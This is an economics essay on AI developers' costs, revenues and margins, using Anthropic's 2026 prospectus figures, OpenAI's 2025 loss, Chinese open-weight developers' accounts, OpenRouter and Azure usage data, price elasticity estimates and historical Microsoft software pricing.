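Developers are growing at about this speed. Anthropic's spending on computing has risen about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If capacity grew as fast as spending, the formula would require a margin of 80 per cent for Anthropic and 75 per cent for OpenAI. A loss at a margin of 50 or 60 per cent would then reflect fast growth and would disappear once growth slowed.

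But the margin also has to last once research slows. A developer that cuts its research while others continue will soon be selling a worse model than they are. If all developers cut back, the followers may catch up with the leader and push the price towards the cost of serving. Existing models would still be useful, and somebody would still sell them at a profit or at least without a loss, but the investors who paid for the research might not get their money back.

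### Anthropic's results in 2026

GPT-5's result came from estimates for one company at the end of 2025. Anthropic's prospectus now gives its actual results up to September 2026. The table below uses figures from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Sacra, Rijo and Tully, 2026), with the first quarter worked out by subtraction.

| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
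| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's filing lists $8.945 billion in computing costs for the first half, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Subtracting the third quarter from Sacra's nine-month total gives the same amount. Some press reports on the first half quote $5.6 billion, but that figure covers only the second quarter.

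In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it was taking in more than two dollars and made an operating profit of $974 million, after paying for research on models it hadn't yet released. That is better than the pattern Amodei described, in which the cost of the next model always wipes out the profit from the current one. Revenue in the first nine months was 13 times what it was a year earlier, while computing costs were about four times as high.

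In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue growth fell to 47 per cent, from 144 per cent in the second quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. Mowshowitz partly attributes the slowdown to models that users liked less than OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra, and also mentions claims that summer is a slow season. He expected growth to pick up again. If he is right about the models, a rival's release can slow a developer's revenue growth within a few months.

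Anthropic blames the loss mainly on two items. One was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations, without which it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The other was the $5.0 billion of costlier short-term computing mentioned earlier. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) cites TechCrunch's view that the weaker margin is more likely to be temporary than lasting.

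Anthropic hasn't said how much extra it pays for short-term capacity, but a premium of about 50 per cent would explain the whole fall from $2.08 to $1.72. To get back to $2.08, Anthropic would have had to spend about $1.7 billion less on computing in the third quarter. It would have saved that much if the $5.0 billion of short-term capacity it bought had cost $3.3 billion under long-term contracts. This assumes that Anthropic bought no short-term capacity in the second quarter. It may have bought some, in which case the premium would have to be higher. A 50 per cent premium is plausible during a chip shortage, but part of the decline could also come from more research or lower prices for customers.

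Anthropic prefers an adjusted measure of profit that excludes both the donation charge and pay in shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's margin by this measure was 15 per cent in the third quarter, down from 19 per cent. Pay in shares came to $1.1 billion. It uses no cash, but it is a real cost to existing shareholders because it reduces their share of the company.

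### Cash and the $104 billion loss

Anthropic's operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using up $2 billion in the same period of 2025. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding.

Anthropic reports such good cash flow partly because it rents most of its computers. It spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first half of the year. Tully points out that it now plans to buy some of its own chips, which will use far more cash upfront. It must also make very large payments under the contracts described earlier.

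Some headlines put Anthropic's loss for the first half of the year at $80 billion. Its net loss over nine months was $104.0 billion, but $94.3 billion of this came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so does the lender's right to them, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss under accounting rules. This loss reflects how much investors think the company is worth and has almost nothing to do with whether Claude earns more than it costs.

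### Why $1.72 isn't a gross margin

The ratio of $1.72 is consistent with very different gross margins, depending on how much of the computing serves customers. If all of it did, the margin before other direct costs would be 42 per cent. If only a third did, serving would cost about 19 cents per dollar of revenue, and the margin would be about 81 per cent.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that most of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half went to research and development. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third went to serving Claude customers. A third would be about $3 billion, or 18 per cent of revenue. This rough figure leaves out the other costs of serving customers, so it can't give an exact gross margin. But it suggests that Anthropic charged customers several times what it paid for the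 computing used to serve them.

How a company records resale through cloud platforms also affects the ratio. If Anthropic recorded these sales as OpenAI does, its revenue would be 6 to 10 per cent lower, and its third-quarter revenue per dollar of computing would be between $1.55 and $1.62.

### The GPT-5 test applied to Anthropic

We can compare Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 with its computing costs in 2025. It spent $4.4 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2025. In the last quarter, it took in about $2.0 billion. That was less than 70 cents per dollar of computing, so it must have spent about $3.0 billion. Its computing costs for 2025 were therefore about $7.4 billion, including the cost of serving customers.

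Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Serving customers cost $3 billion, and the cloud platforms' cut was about $1.3 billion if they still kept 16 cents on the dollar, which leaves about $12 billion. Six months of sales therefore paid for a whole year of computing, with more than $4 billion left over.

Staff and other costs use up most of what remains. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $2.9 billion on these in 2025, which brings the year's bill to $10.3 billion. Anthropic also had to pay the people who ran and sold Claude in 2026. The result is probably near break-even or a little better for half a year of sales, and Anthropic kept selling some of those models afterwards.

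GPT-5 recovered about 40 per cent of the cost of four months of research, so Anthropic did much better. But the test favors fast-growing companies because it compares this year's sales with last year's smaller costs. If Anthropic's revenue had stayed at its level from the last quarter of 2025, the company would have taken in only $4.1 billion in six months and failed the test badly. The test also leaves out the part of the research behind its 2026 models that took place in 2026. Amodei's claim therefore looks right for Anthropic's recent models, but this depended on sales growing severalfold within months of the spending.

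### OpenAI's loss in 2025

OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which took the figures from an audited statement that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, but as with Anthropic, the operating loss is the better guide to the business.

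The audited statement also allows a rough check on the GPT-5 study. The study estimates that OpenAI lost about 5 cents on each dollar of revenue before counting research and Microsoft's share. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost about $0.7 billion over the full year. Adding $15 billion for research and $2.6 billion for Microsoft gives a loss of about $18 billion, somewhat below the audited figure. The study's estimates therefore seem about right for the company as a whole, and if anything slightly understate its loss.

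Sevilla and colleagues compare OpenAI with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. OpenAI's operating loss for 2025 alone is nearly two-thirds of that. Uber's eventual profit is a hopeful precedent, but unlike OpenAI, Uber didn't have to replace its main product every few months.

OpenAI's gross margin fell from about 40 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025, while its revenue more than tripled. Software companies usually expect their margins to rise as they grow, because they spread their fixed costs over more customers. A model needs computing for every request, so extra customers improve the margin less, especially if many of them don't pay.

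Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $9.7 billion of costs on $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025, or about $2.16 per dollar of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1.04 per dollar. The two companies looked fairly similar a year ago, and OpenAI's costs could fall relative to its revenue in the same way if its sales grow as Anthropic's did, so the current gap doesn't show that Anthropic has found a better business. Anthropic also relies more on business customers and has no free service on the scale of ChatGPT.

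### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and MiniMax, went public in January 2026 and had to release detailed accounts. Epoch AI took the following figures from the listing documents.

| | Zhipu, January to June 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27 million | $53 million |
| Computing for inference | $9 million | $38 million |
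| Computing for research | $183 million | $142 million |
| Staff | $72 million | $48 million |
| Other costs | $48 million | $86 million |
| Total costs | $312 million | $314 million |

Both companies earned more from customers than they spent on inference. Zhipu had $18 million left over after six months, and MiniMax had $15 million after nine. At those rates, Zhipu would need about five years to pay for its six months of research computing, and MiniMax would need about seven years to pay for its nine months. Both periods are much longer than GPT-5's ten months.

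Both companies were young and had few paying customers, and the figures are more than a year old, so they don't show how the companies are doing now. The accounts also don't separate two effects of publishing a model's weights, which probably makes it harder to earn money from the model but may attract users who would never otherwise have tried a little-known company's product.

The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax show that cheap models can come from companies that lose a lot of money. Zhipu's costs were nearly 12 times its revenue, and MiniMax's were about six times. The pressure that open-weight models put on American developers' prices therefore depends partly on investors who are willing to cover such losses. If those investors stopped doing so, fewer new open-weight models would be released. Existing ones would remain available, since nobody can recall weights that thousands of people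 have already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind the frontier.

### How long a model goes on earning

The payback time for GPT-5 depends on treating 11 December as the end of its life. But a developer can keep selling an old model after releasing a new one, often to customers who would find it costly to switch. The study counts such sales towards whichever model is newest, so it credits GPT-5 with fees from GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2 with any later fees from GPT-5. In a growing company, the later GPT-5 fees are likely to exceed the GPT-4o fees, so the method probably undercounts what GPT-5 earned.

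Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $0.5 billion of gross profit a month for four months. If sales then stop, the developer has recovered $2 billion and loses the other $3 billion. If the model instead keeps earning half as much a month as before, the developer recovers the remaining $3 billion in another year, 16 months after launch.

The effect on the developer also depends on where the other half of the customers went. If they moved to its own newer model, the developer still receives their fees and can put them towards that model's cost. If they moved to a rival, it has lost the fees but still has to cover its costs. Quarterly accounts combine all of a developer's models, so a company that keeps replacing its own products before rivals can may report the same revenue as one whose old models sell for years. The first company has to keep spending heavily to maintain that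 revenue, while the second could cut its research and remain profitable for some time.

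## Price and usage data: are models becoming interchangeable?

Company accounts don't show which models customers switch between, but OpenRouter and Azure have detailed records of what customers use. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models from different companies through a single connection. Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, sells a smaller range to larger firms. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses data from both to study what businesses pay for models and how often they change them.

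The study uses data from OpenRouter's public pages, including old copies in the Internet Archive. These provide prices from July 2023 and a full daily record of usage from January 2025. The Azure data cover each firm's daily use of each model from July 2023 to June 2025. To compare models of different quality, the study uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that combines eight benchmarks.

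Neither service is typical of the market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and nearly half of recent usage was for programming. They have also chosen a service that makes switching easy. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter accounts for just under 1 per cent of the inference market. Azure's customers are more established, but it didn't offer Anthropic's or Google's models during the study, so its data can't show firms leaving OpenAI for either company. Neither dataset includes ChatGPT subscribers.

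### The price of 2023's best performance

By the end of 2025, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth of what that performance had cost two years earlier. But the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. Customers moved to better models instead of paying less for the same ones. In January the median token came from a model that scored 0.30 on the index, and in December it came from one that scored 0.44.

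A developer can therefore hold its price per token steady if it keeps improving its models and its customers keep upgrading. Closed developers, which keep their models' weights private, were doing roughly this. Most of their models stayed at the launch price the whole time they were available, and a new version often cost about the same as the one it replaced. Anthropic, for example, charged nearly the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. Weighted by usage, prices changed in about 1 per cent of weeks for closed models and over 10 per cent for open-weight models.

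Most customers upgraded, but not to the best model. In December 2025, 90 per cent of tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less, although the best model scored over 0.7. Models used for programming had the highest average score, 0.51, while those used for translation averaged 0.32. So for much of this work, customers didn't think the best model was worth its price.

Prices varied even more between uses. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation (getting web pages to rank higher) and 17 cents for translation. Legal work averaged only 16 cents, although lawyers are some of the most sought-after customers in AI. Law firms mostly buy finished software, so the price of legal work on OpenRouter is probably a poor guide to what they would pay.

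### The open-weight discount

Open-weight models cost about 87 per cent less than closed ones with the same index score. Demirer and colleagues, who round this to 90 per cent, compared 152 models and adjusted for differences such as age and how much text a model can take in at once. In the 2026 journal version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report a similar discount and the same thousandfold fall in price.

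Competition between hosts, the companies that run models for customers, helps explain the discount. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. At least ten hosts offered each of the 14 most widely available open-weight models, while most closed models had only one.

If the models were interchangeable, customers should have moved to the cheaper ones. Weekly figures from Demirer and colleagues show the open-weight share of tokens rising from about 25 per cent in January 2025 to 45 per cent in August, then falling back to 25 per cent by December, although they say in their introduction that it stayed below 30 per cent. Customers may want something besides intelligence, but *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a commentary on the study, infers this from a stable share of 30 per cent, which the weekly figures don't show.

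The fall after August is also weak evidence that customers preferred to pay for quality, because open-weight models were losing ground to competition that was also very cheap. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to closed models from Elon Musk's company xAI, such as Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap coding model. xAI subsidised its price, and at least one popular coding app offered it free.

Nagle and Yue similarly estimate that closed models handled nearly 80 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and that open models cost 87 per cent less to use, according to MIT Sloan's summary of their paper. *Revealing the hidden economics of open models in the AI era* puts closed models' share of revenue at 96 per cent and their price at about six times that of open models. These figures are consistent, since 80 per cent of the tokens at six times the price comes to 96 per cent of the revenue.

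MIT Sloan adds that open models start at about 90 per cent of closed models' performance and can quickly close the gap. Nagle and Yue calculate that average prices would fall by more than 70 per cent if customers switched to open models where it made sense. Many customers may be overpaying out of habit or caution, in which case closed developers could lose this income as buyers learn more. Alternatively, the benchmarks may not measure some qualities that are worth paying for. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and both are probably true of some customers.

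Use of open-weight models on OpenRouter has since grown sharply, and they now handle most of its tokens. This makes it harder to argue that customers have a settled preference for closed models. But developers' revenue depends on price as well as token volume. If closed models handled only 31 per cent of tokens and still cost six times as much per token, they would earn about 73 per cent of the revenue.

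### Fast turnover, with some loyalty

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held first place on the quality index for about a year. Other developers began to overtake OpenAI in April 2024, and since then the lead has changed more often, usually by smaller margins.

Usage has changed even faster. The ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60 per cent of its tokens, up from about 30 per cent in September. None of them had been released by February. Anthropic's share of tokens reached 50 per cent early in the year, Google's passed 40 per cent by mid-year, and xAI then took the lead after releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

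These figures suggest that customers have little loyalty, but when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it mostly replaced its own product and kept the customers. Demirer and colleagues compared usage in the 20 days before and after several launches, including this one. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed.

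The success of Grok Code Fast 1 didn't visibly reduce the use of other leading models either. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, continued on much the same trend. When total use is growing, a developer can lose market share without losing customers. If Anthropic keeps selling 40 billion tokens a day while the total rises from 80 billion to 120 billion, its share falls from a half to a third.

But three weeks is a short time, and some customers may have left later. Without the new model, Anthropic might also have won some of the growth that went to xAI. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share gradually while use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off. This could be a slow loss of customers that would not show up in a launch study.

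In the Azure data, about a quarter of firms used more than one model in a given month in mid-2023, and about half did by mid-2025. But most firms with several models put more than 90 per cent of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out alternatives, not assigning different tasks to different models.

A firm can concentrate its usage on one model without being locked in, because a firm that moved all its work to a new model every spring would still look concentrated in almost every month. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of Azure's customers using the two most popular existing models fell immediately and steeply. Azure's data also leave out what firms buy elsewhere, so some customers who seem loyal may have been using Claude through Amazon. If firms do concentrate their usage this way, a developer that becomes a firm's main supplier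 gets nearly all of its spending on models, and can lose nearly all of it at once if the firm switches.

### What happens when the price halves

Falling prices would do less harm to developers if customers responded by buying much more. Price elasticity, the usual measure of this response, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1 per cent. A price cut raises revenue if elasticity is above one and lowers it if elasticity is below one.

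Estimating how much customers respond to price is hard because good models tend to be both expensive and popular. A simple comparison of models would make it seem that customers hardly care about price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing hosts that sell the same open-weight model. Suppose two hosts sell the same DeepSeek model, and one cuts its price by 10 per cent while the other doesn't. Because the model is the same, a difference in how their sales change is more likely to come from the price.

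In simplified form, they estimated

log *Q* = −*ε* log *P* + speed, delay and text limit + host's usual sales + model's sales that day

where *Q* is the number of tokens a host sells of one model in a day, *P* is the price and *ε* is the elasticity. The term for the host's usual sales removes lasting differences, such as a better reputation. The last term removes anything that affects every host of the model on that day, such as a rival's launch.

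The estimated price elasticity of demand was 1.11, based on 32,539 daily observations. Without adjustments for the model and the host, it was only 0.55. The main estimate has a standard error of 0.22, so its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. Because that interval includes values above and below 1, we can't tell whether a price cut would raise or lower revenue.

A price cut may reduce profit even if it raises revenue. Suppose a developer sells one unit for $1 and pays 30 cents to serve it, leaving a gross profit of 70 cents. It then halves the price. With an elasticity of 1.1, customers buy 2.14 times as much (2^1.1). Revenue rises by 7 per cent to $1.07, but each unit now earns only 20 cents, so gross profit falls to 43 cents. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

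| Price | Elasticity | Serving cost per unit | Units sold | Revenue | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | – | $0.30 | 1.00 | $1.00 | $0.70 |
| $0.50 | 0.7 | $0.30 | 1.62 | $0.81 | $0.32 |
| $0.50 | 1.1 | $0.30 | 2.14 | $1.07 | $0.43 |
| $0.50 | 1.8 | $0.30 | 3.48 | $1.74 | $0.70 |
| $0.50 | 1.1 | $0.15 | 2.14 | $1.07 | $0.75 |

If serving costs don't change when the price is halved, the developer needs an elasticity of about 1.8 to keep its profit. If serving costs also halve, an elasticity of 1.1 is enough to raise profit by 7 per cent. At an elasticity of 1.1, the developer in this example increases its profit as long as serving a unit costs less than about 17 cents after the price cut.

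The short-run price elasticity of demand for the market as a whole is probably below 1.1. When one host cuts its price, part of its extra business comes from other hosts, which would not happen if they all cut prices together. OpenRouter's software also affects the estimate because it chooses a host, partly on price, when the customer doesn't. Some of the measured response therefore comes from this routing rule rather than from customers deciding to buy more.

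Demand could respond far more strongly to lower prices over several years. A firm that pays $1 to have a model review a contract may check only its new ones. At 10 cents it could check every contract it has ever signed, but first it has to build the system, test it and persuade its lawyers to trust it. Estimates based on daily price changes can't capture a response that takes a year. Use of AI has grown enormously as prices have fallen, although better models and new products must account for a good part of that growth.

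The estimate is also surprisingly low for identical products. Even copies of the same model aren't perfect substitutes, at least over a few days. If customers saw no difference between two hosts, a tiny price cut would win nearly all the business, and the elasticity would be enormous. But hosts charge very different prices for the same model, and the expensive ones keep some customers. Hosts differ in speed and how they handle data, and customers may not check prices every day.

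### Prices in 2026

The price of a fixed level of performance has kept falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that it drops by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

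Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* had earlier put the fall at 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a fall of 5- to 10-fold. Demirer and colleagues' thousandfold fall over two years is about 32-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they use different units. A model with a low token price may generate ten times as many tokens before it answers, so the price per token can fall much faster than the cost per answer.

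All these estimates depend on benchmarks. If a small model matches a large one on a science test but makes more mistakes in a long coding project, its price isn't the price of the large model's performance. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market, though they believe their figures are reasonably representative.

Customers who want the newest large models still pay high prices. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, an improved version of a model from June, at the same base price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). At these rates, a task with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens would cost $1.50. It would cost 13 cents at typical OpenRouter prices from 2025, which were $1 per million tokens for input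 and $3 for output.

List prices leave out discounts. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Nolan, Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and lower prices on new model versions reduced its revenue by "approximately $600 million" between the second and third quarters of 2026. Total revenue still rose to $17.0 billion because customers used the models much more.

Without the price cuts, and with the same usage, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, and growth would have been 52 per cent instead of 47. The cuts therefore reduced revenue by about $600 million, or 3.4 per cent. That is a modest effect on sales, but a price cut doesn't reduce the cost of serving customers, so nearly all of the lost revenue comes out of profit. The $600 million is slightly more than Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter. Some of the extra usage may have come only because prices were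 lower, in which case the cuts cost less than this.

A customer can also cut its bill without any change in prices by sending easy work to a cheaper model, as executives have said they increasingly do. Suppose a firm pays $1.50 for each of 1,000 tasks, and a cheaper model can do 700 of them equally well for 13 cents each. Moving those 700 tasks cuts the firm's bill by 64 per cent, from $1,500 to $541. The developer of the expensive model loses 70 per cent of its revenue from this firm, unless the firm chooses one of that developer's own smaller models for the easy tasks.

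Some customers have strong reasons to try this. A consultant told Axios in June that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". These are anecdotes, but the OpenRouter data support the idea that a lot of work doesn't need the best model, so customers could route much more of it to cheaper ones.

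### How rivals catch up

OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, improved the top index score by about as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5, and rivals quickly followed. DeepSeek's R1 was comparable to some closed frontier models, and DeepSeek published the model's weights and a description of its training. The price of o1-level performance has, if anything, fallen faster than the price of GPT-4-level performance.

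Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can adapt it to particular tasks or find cheaper ways to run it without repeating the original training. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A customer satisfied with last year's best model may soon be able to run something similar on a desktop computer. Epoch AI concluded that a developer would find it hard to keep an advantage based on a fixed level of capability.

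Rivals can also learn from a closed model by distillation, which means sending it a large number of questions and training their own model to imitate its answers. At $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000, plus whatever the rival pays for the questions. The original developer may have spent billions of dollars on research to produce the model.

Distillation copies only part of what a model can do. The imitator's model may do well on the kinds of question it was trained on and fail on others, so a customer who needs reliable work on unusual problems could still have good reason to pay for the original. The imitator also needs a capable model to start with, computing power for training and a good choice of questions.

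Developers can make distillation harder. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences by preventing new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the model's reasoning. This presumably makes it harder to collect that reasoning in bulk. But developers still have to sell ordinary answers, and a rival can buy them, perhaps through somebody else's account. Every extra restriction also risks annoying honest customers.

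### What customers pay extra for

A reliable model can cost less overall than one with a lower token price, because it needs fewer retries and less human checking. A business that answers customers with a model also needs a service that is rarely slow or unavailable, and the hosts of open-weight models vary a great deal in speed.

Models also differ in ways that a single index doesn't measure. Customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet in substantial amounts after Claude 4 Sonnet came out, even though the newer model had better benchmark scores and cost about the same. Some had probably tuned their instructions to the older model or preferred how it worked. Until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived, programmers on OpenRouter favoured Claude, while Google's models led in many other uses.

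The tools built around a model can also keep customers from switching. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argued in June 2026 that closed developers had found extremely strong demand for their agents, which carry out long tasks such as writing software. It expects these developers to keep earning money from the most valuable office work while open models spread more slowly through the rest of the economy. It is less convinced that closed developers will use AI to improve their models so fast that nobody can catch up.

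Banks and other regulated firms need to know what happens to their data. Forkast reports that Anthropic worked with more than 100 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and Visa, on safeguards that let customers keep data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic doesn't charge extra for the safeguards. Forkast sees this as a way to make it harder for customers to leave, since a bank would have to approve a new supplier's arrangements before switching. But an open-weight model can also satisfy a strict bank, because the bank can run it on its own machines without sending data to anyone.

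A shortage of computing still helps to protect developers' margins. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* states that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. But it also lists an estimate that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing grew 2.6-fold. If demand grows more slowly than that capacity, the shortage will protect margins less.

Developers can also hold back their best models. Anthropic limits Claude Mythos 5.1, which is more restricted than Fable, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences. A rival can't easily distil a model it can't access, while Anthropic can still use it for its own research. But a restricted model brings in less money from outside customers, so the developer has to recover its cost from a few partners or through better products later.

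### Spellbook changes supplier

When Anthropic launched a rival legal product, Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI. Spellbook must have adapted its contract-review software to Claude to some extent, but that didn't stop it from switching. The move suggests that it saw OpenAI's models as an acceptable substitute, but OpenAI is also a leading closed developer, so we can't tell whether Spellbook would have accepted an open-weight model.

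OpenAI has also entered the legal market, announcing a version of its GPT-6 Astra model for law firms and legal software companies, with added settings and tools (*Introducing Astra for Law*, 2026). Software companies Harvey and Legora will be able to build on it. This makes OpenAI a supplier to legal software companies and, for some law firms, an alternative to them. According to Ambrogi's *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal, Becoming the Fourth AI Giant* (2026), Microsoft in October became the fourth AI giant in five months to build products for lawyers.

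A company like Spellbook will therefore find it increasingly hard to buy a leading model from a developer that doesn't compete with it. It might divide its spending among several suppliers to avoid depending too much on any one of them, or use open-weight models through a hosting company that has no legal product. Either choice would make developers' income from such customers less secure.

The developer may still earn more overall. If it makes $30 million a year in gross profit from legal software companies and loses half of that profit, its own legal product has to make more than $15 million a year in gross profit to leave it better off. Law firms may pay much more for a finished product than software companies pay for tokens. But the developer also has to sell and support the product, and companies in other industries may worry that it will compete with them next.

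### Old capability and new margins

Developers may keep their margins on new capability even as the price of old capability falls. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of performance drops by about 66 per cent a quarter at first, and by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. They suggest this may be because developers can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down.

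Suppose a developer releases the only model that can do a certain job, and it charges $1 per job and pays 30 cents to serve it. If the price falls by 66 per cent a quarter, a competitor will offer the same job for 34 cents after three months and about 12 cents after six. If the developer's serving cost stays at 30 cents, matching those prices would leave it with a margin of 4 cents per job after three months and a loss of about 18 cents after six.

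If the developer's serving cost falls at the same rate, to about 3.5 cents after six months, it can match the 12-cent price and keep a gross margin of 70 per cent. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, similarly argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier developers are also making each level of performance cheaper to run. But even with the same percentage margin, the developer would earn 8 cents a job instead of 70, and would need nearly nine times as many jobs within six months to make the same gross profit.

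The reason prices are falling therefore matters. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* points out that competition will stop lowering prices once they reach the competitive level, while technical progress could continue for longer. The analysis uses open-weight models to try to isolate the technical part, since hosts that compete to sell the same model have little room to charge much above cost. Epoch AI's 13-fold figure combines the effects of competition and technical progress, so it doesn't show how much of the fall has come out of developers' margins.

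Meanwhile, the developer has usually released a better model and is charging $1 for a harder job. Judging by Anthropic's figures, this strategy seems to have still been working in the third quarter of 2026. Its price cuts came to about 3.4 per cent of revenue, whereas the price of a fixed level of performance typically falls by 47 per cent in a quarter. Most of its revenue evidently came from customers who couldn't get what they needed at the lowest price on the market, or who weren't willing to switch to get it.

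The 3.4 per cent combines two kinds of price cut. Anthropic may charge less for a new version because that version costs less to serve, in which case it can keep its margin. When a large customer negotiates a discount on the same model, the serving cost does not change, so the whole discount comes out of Anthropic's margin.

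## How software and cloud prices behaved as the products improved

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling by roughly half every quarter. Software and cloud computing also became much cheaper relative to what they could do, yet Microsoft and Amazon, the largest sellers, made a great deal of money from them.

### Separating price from quality

Suppose a cloud company rents out two machines, one with 4 gigabytes of memory for 5 cents an hour and one with 8 gigabytes for 8 cents. The next year it replaces both with a 16-gigabyte machine for 8 cents. The listed price is still 8 cents, but customers get twice as much memory for it.

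A matched-model index compares the price of the same product in two periods. It has nothing to compare here because no machine was on sale in both years. If the company had kept selling the 8-gigabyte machine at 8 cents, the index would show no change in price.

A hedonic index estimates how much each feature adds to the price. In the first year, doubling the memory raised the price by 60 per cent, so a 16-gigabyte machine would have cost about 12.8 cents. It actually costs 8 cents, so the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 37.5 per cent. With many products and features, economists usually estimate

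ln *P* = *a* + *b*₁*X*₁ + *b*₂*X*₂ + … + *dD*

where *P* is the price, each *X* is a feature such as memory or processor power, and each *b* measures how much that feature adds. *D* is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second, so *d* is the change in price that the features don't explain.

The result depends on which features the economist includes. If the new machine breaks down more often and the formula omits reliability, the index overstates the price drop. Neither kind of index includes the seller's costs, so we need company accounts to find out what happened to margins.

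### Microsoft's prices and profits

White, Abel and colleagues, in *Hedonic Price Indexes for Personal Computer Operating Systems and Productivity Suites*, studied prices that retailers advertised in *PC World* magazine from 1984 to 2000. They adjusted for features such as compatibility and how well the programs in a suite worked together. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 15 to 18 per cent a year for operating systems and by 13 to 16 per cent for office suites, rates at which prices halve every four or five years.

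Jaison Abel, Ernst Berndt and Alan White found in *Price Indexes for Microsoft's Personal Computer Software Products* (2003) that a matched-model index of Microsoft's prices fell by only about 4 per cent a year between July 1993 and June 2001. The two studies cover different years and sellers, so the difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that customers gained more from better software than from lower prices on existing products.

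In the year to June 2003, Microsoft made $8.40 billion of operating income on $10.39 billion of revenue from Windows for personal computers, a margin of 81 per cent, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. The division that sold Office had a margin of 76 per cent. These figures leave out some shared research and administration costs, which Microsoft recorded separately as part of a $3.04 billion loss. Even if that whole loss were charged to these two divisions, their combined margin would be 63 per cent.

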